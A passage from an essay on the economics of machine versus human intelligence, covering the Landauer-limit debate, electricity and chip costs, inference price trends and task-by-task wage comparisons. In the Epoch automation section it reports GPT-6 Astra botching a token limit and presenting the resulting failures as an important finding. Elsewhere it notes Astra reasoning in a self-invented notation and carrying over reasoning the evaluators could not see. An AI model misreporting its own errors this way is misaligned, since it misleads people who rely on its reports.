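The first is multiplication. Nothing in physics requires a machine to multiply in analogue form, and DaemonicSigil calculated that multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally requires erasing only about 16 bits, which would take nearly 20,000 times less energy than Cannell's figure. Cannell answered that this calculation ignores the wiring inside a real digital multiplier.

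Heat jostles the parts of a computer, so a bit needs about 50 times the Landauer energy to hold its value reliably, and Cannell counted all of that energy as lost at each erasure. DaemonicSigil objected that a machine can in principle recover most of it, as one of the papers Cannell cited says. But only *reversible* computers, which avoid discarding information, would do this, and Cannell said hardly anyone was working on them.

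The last is wiring. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, gives a more practical version. Ordinary transistors need about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both, and because the loss rises with the square of the voltage, the wires use around half a million times more energy than they need to. Byrnes lists several devices that could fix this, such as tiny voltage converters, and some exist as laboratory demonstrations. He is not optimistic that any of them will reach commercial chips.

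When pressed, Cannell said that he had meant only conventional computers and should have written "limits for conventional computation" every time. That is a weaker claim than "thermodynamic limits", because it is a forecast about engineering rather than a law of nature, though it may still be a good forecast.

Two physicists Carlsmith had consulted for his estimate shared Yudkowsky's view of the physics. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Jared Kaplan thought the brain almost certainly does many orders of magnitude less computation than the roughly 10²² bit erasures a second that its energy would allow. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel says the brain is very unlikely to compute anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentions biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

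Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, invited people to examine the technical claims, and more than a hundred comments followed. He gave $150 each to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, Erdil and a commenter called spxtr, who had worked through the example of an ordinary coaxial cable that loses less energy than Cannell's wiring limit permits. He described himself as a layman and awarded the prizes for moving the debate forward, not for being right. He had once given a talk on Cannell's views, but the contest left him much more sceptical of them. He later said that the Landauer argument doesn't hold up but that most of the rest of the analysis does.

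### Power is the cheap part

Who won the contest hardly matters for Kelly's claim. Suppose Cannell is right and no conventional machine will ever think on much less power than a brain. A brain uses about 20 watts, which would cost a fifth of a cent an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Byrnes remarked during the contest that even a server that matched the brain's performance using 1,000 times as much power would cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. That server would draw 20 kilowatts, or $2 of electricity an hour at the same rate.

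Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum that hosted much of this debate, told Cannell that a superintelligence could simply make a brain the size of a factory. Another commenter compared birds with jets. A bird may fly further per calorie, but a jet is faster and carries more passengers, and fuel is cheap enough that airlines accept the waste. Cannell agreed that energy isn't the main constraint on early human-level systems, though he expected it to become a larger part of their cost. In the contest thread he called the production of GPUs "by far the current bottleneck".

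Chip prices support Kelly's claim, because the hardware costs much more than the electricity to run it. An H100 running at its full 700 watts for three years uses about 18,000 kilowatt-hours, or $1,800 of electricity. If the card cost only $10,000, the 2020 price Carlsmith used for the much weaker V100, electricity would be about 15% of the combined cost. H100s have usually sold for $20,000 to $30,000, so the share is between 6% and 8%, not counting cooling. The newer chips of 2025 and 2026 draw more power but also cost more, so their share is probably similar.

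Even when electricity is a small share of an emulation's total cost, the emulation can still need a lot of power. If an H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the roadmap's spiking emulation needs 1,000 of them, which draw 700 kilowatts and use $70 of electricity an hour. An electrophysiological emulation needs 7 gigawatts, the output of several large nuclear power stations. A metabolome emulation needs 7 terawatts, and Cannell put the whole world's power production at under 5 terawatts.

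On these figures, the answer to Chirimuuta's question about the brain's chemistry is that today's energy supply is the obstacle, and more efficient chips or more power stations could overcome it. Energy would be a far larger obstacle only if a working copy had to follow single molecules, which would take the output of about 18,000 suns.

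## What human-level work costs on machines that do not copy the brain

The figures so far are the costs of copying a brain. Two writers who responded directly to Kelly in 2017 pointed out that copying one is unnecessary.

Ed Felten replied on the Princeton CITP blog that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's heresies were true. It would only need to be better than us, not humanlike or unlimited. It could be better even if intelligence has many dimensions. Playing centre field in baseball takes several separate skills, and every major-league centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them. He expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another. A reader objected that if machines work differently from us, calling both "intelligent" changes the terms of the comparison. That may be a fair complaint about the word, but it doesn't matter to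 someone paying for finished work.

A blogger known as Kaura addressed the third heresy more specifically in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura accepted that people might do human-style reasoning more efficiently than silicon ever could, but argued that a dangerous system could get things done without reasoning that way. It would need to keep track of the world and work out which actions serve its goals, and Kaura saw no reason why silicon should be bad at that.

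Kaura also gave a reason to expect the non-human route to be cheaper. Brains evolved to help animals reproduce, so they spend much of their effort on staying alive and getting along with others. An engineer can leave most of that out. This also offers a reply to Chirimuuta. She may be right that evolution wasted very little, but it was economizing on a different job from the one an engineer wants done.

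Kelly could accept nearly all of this. He expected machines to be capable and to think in ways alien to humans. He compared them to aircraft, which don't flap their wings and so have never been held back by the difficulty of copying a bird.

### Likeness without tissue

Neither reply shows that Kelly was wrong to tie humanlike thought to humanlike tissue. Language models are better evidence that he was, since he now thinks they pick up some patterns of human thinking.

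Similar output is weak evidence of a similar process, though. Newer image generators make pictures that are harder to recognize as AI-generated, but they don't work any more like a camera than older ones did. In a test listed among the *Data Insights* of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, US adults recognized images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney as AI-generated about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, close to guessing.

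Watching how a machine reaches its answer is more informative. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organizers first tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions people needed to finish each level. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. The organizers had expected machines to need much more trial and error than people.

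Astra worked partly as a careful person might, writing notes on where objects were, what the rules seemed to be and what to do next. But it wrote them in a terse algebra that it made up as it went along, and the setup with the best scores also carried over reasoning that ARC Prize couldn't see. The artificial neurons underneath are even less humanlike. Each one adds up its inputs and passes the sum through a simple curve. According to *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* (Chiel, Coggan and colleagues, 2026), this has little in common with a living nerve cell, whose synapses can themselves process information.

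Machines have thus produced much humanlike behaviour without humanlike tissue. This doesn't refute Kelly, who can reply that the thinking behind the behaviour still isn't humanlike. But the cost of humanlike thinking matters less as machines become able to do more human work without it.

### The price of a fixed ability

People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper are often talking about different costs. The most encouraging figures track the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability from year to year.

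Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of inference (running a trained model, as opposed to training it) for a given level of performance falls to between a fifth and a tenth of its previous level each year. In April 2025, a model needed about 43 million tokens of output to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December 2025, a newer model needed about 5 million. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, which is equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Kelly estimates a slightly slower decline, with the cost halving every six or seven months.

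Chips account for only a small part of this. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the performance of AI chips per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If the total improvement is five- to tenfold a year, something else must contribute a factor of three to seven. Most of that presumably comes from software. Engineers train small models to imitate larger ones, get models to reason more briefly, and reduce the arithmetic per token.

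An emulation would benefit from cheaper chips but much less from the other improvements. Its programmers can write a better simulator, but they can't replace the brain's process with a shorter one, because that process is what they are trying to copy. If these trends hold, human-level performance will keep getting cheaper relative to humanlike thought, perhaps severalfold each year. That supports Kelly's claim about emulation but makes it less important.

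The five- to tenfold figure calls for caution because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. There is also probably a size below which a model can't do general work at all. Prices per token are an even worse guide. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reported that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. That figure covers a past period and leaves out models that reason at length before answering, which can use far more tokens on the same question.

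### One task against one wage

An employer cares about the cost of a finished task, including failed attempts and the time someone spends checking the work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models on sale in November 2026, costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. If it reads a million tokens and writes 460,000 during a task, the bill is $8 + $18.40 = $26.40. That is realistic for a hard task. The model averaged $26.54 and 45 minutes per task on benchmarks run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*.

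Suppose also that the task would take a software engineer four hours at $120 an hour, that the model gets it right half the time, and that the engineer checks every attempt and does the failed ones by hand.

| Average cost per task | If checking takes 30 minutes | If checking takes 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | $26.40 | $26.40 |
| Checking | $60 | $240 |
| Redoing half the tasks by hand | $240 | $240 |
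| Total | $326.40 | $506.40 |

Doing the task by hand costs $480. Using the model with a quick check saves about a third of that. Using it with a slow check loses money, and would break even only if the tokens were free. In general, using the model saves money when its success rate times the cost of doing the work by hand is more than the cost of the tokens and the checking. Here, the success rate must be above 18% with the quick check and above 56% with the slow one.

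The price of tokens matters more for small jobs. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks don't justify the price of Fable 5.2, and O'Shei suggests saving such models for work that cheaper ones fail at.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models work that their own organization does regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded it by the standards they apply to staff. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but an editor would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then treated those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

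A cluttered chart is obvious at a glance, but catching a mistake like Astra's requires going through the experiment's setup, so the slow check is probably more realistic for research. Newer models haven't solved the problem either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026), a follow-up, tested six models, and none met the standard for employees. However, Hong and colleagues had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step, which is the kind of gradual takeover Felten predicted.

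The puzzle games allow a more direct comparison, and people cost less. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed, or roughly $17.78 per finished game. GPT-6 Astra's best run solved 99.9% of the test and cost $18,817, which would pay for about 1,060 finished games at the human rate. The test almost certainly has far fewer games than that, because 500 people playing nine games each would have given each of 1,060 games only about four players, hardly enough for a useful median.

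That price depends heavily on the software around the model. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% for $26,098 when it could carry forward only its own notes. With OpenAI's tools for preserving its earlier reasoning, it scored 98.6% for $17,332. Turning the reasoning off raised the bill to $23,457. If costs fall as fast as Epoch AI estimates, the best run would cost between about $1,900 and $3,800 a year later, and the break-even point would drop to between 100 and 200 games.

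### When the hardest tasks cost more

The cost of a fixed ability can fall while the cost of the best available ability rises. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility in December 2025, using data from METR, a group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and estimates how long a task takes them when a model succeeds at it half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

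In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord examined what models cost per hour of the human work they replace. At their most economical task lengths, the models he examined ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for an engineer. They cost much more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, practical use would fall further and further behind METR's headline results.

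Ord warned against relying too heavily on the OpenAI figures, because METR had estimated them from the prices of an older model. His method may also exaggerate hourly costs. It divides a model's spending limit by its horizon, but the limit has to be high enough for the longest tasks the model manages, which can be much longer than the horizon. For example, a model might spend $10 on one-hour tasks and $100 on four-hour tasks, and have a horizon of two hours. Dividing the $100 limit by two hours gives $50 an hour, although the model spends at most $25 an hour on either kind of task.

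Epoch AI replied that Ord had compared only models that were state of the art at release, so his data couldn't show how quickly each ability got cheaper afterwards. This seems right to me, but it matters only if abilities keep getting cheaper.

If the trend continues, after a year o3's cost would fall from $350 an hour to between $35 and $70, well below the engineer's rate. A task that costs ten times a person's wage when a machine first manages it would match that wage in 12 to 17 months. High initial costs would then delay the use of AI but not limit it permanently.

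Large bills are weaker evidence than Ord's because they don't show how much work the money bought. In April 2026, Nvidia's Bryan Catanzaro said his team's computing cost far more than its employees (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). The creator of the software project OpenClaw spent $1.3 million in a month on 100 coding agents. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts that at $13,000 per agent, or $3,000 with optimization. An engineer at $120 an hour costs about $19,000 for a 160-hour month, so even the higher figure would be cheaper if an agent did as much useful work as an engineer, but nobody established that it did. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month, but people often buy more of something because it has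 become a better deal.

### Nine months, or twenty years

Training costs have risen most clearly. Epoch AI estimates that they grow 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in 2023. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. By arithmetic alone, that is enough to run 1,500 of the roadmap's spiking emulations, but only about a seventh of what one electrophysiological emulation would need.

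The nine months Kelly cites produce only a newborn, who needs some twenty years of upbringing and schooling to become an engineer. Nobody can copy that engineer, so the next one has to start from birth too. A company, however, can train a model once and run as many copies as it has chips for.

Suppose that raising and educating one person costs $500,000. Anthropic's $10 billion would pay for 20,000 people, who would do 800,000 years of work over 40-year careers. Now suppose that the whole $10 billion went into training one model, which surely overstates the cost, and that a better model replaced it after a year. To match the 20,000 people, its copies would have to do the work of 800,000 full-time employees during that year. That is a demanding target, and a model's short working life is a disadvantage that Kelly could have cited. But a cheaper training run would lower the target in proportion,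 and each extra copy needs only more chips and electricity, whereas each extra person needs another $500,000 and twenty years.

People still have some advantages, most clearly in energy. ARC Prize priced the electricity equivalent of a player's brain at 0.6 cents for the 90-minute session. But employers have to pay people a wage, and the $115 fee was about 19,000 times the cost of that energy.

Physical work is probably another case where human-level performance is expensive. Chiel and colleagues cite the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that many things people find easy are extremely hard for machines, and they give driving to work as an example. His observation is about difficulty more than price, but a machine that needs constant supervision is rarely cheap.

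They also say that AI systems typically don't learn from a single example, as people and animals often do. That still fairly describes training, in which a language model takes in far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. It is less true of a trained model facing a new problem, since GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people needed.
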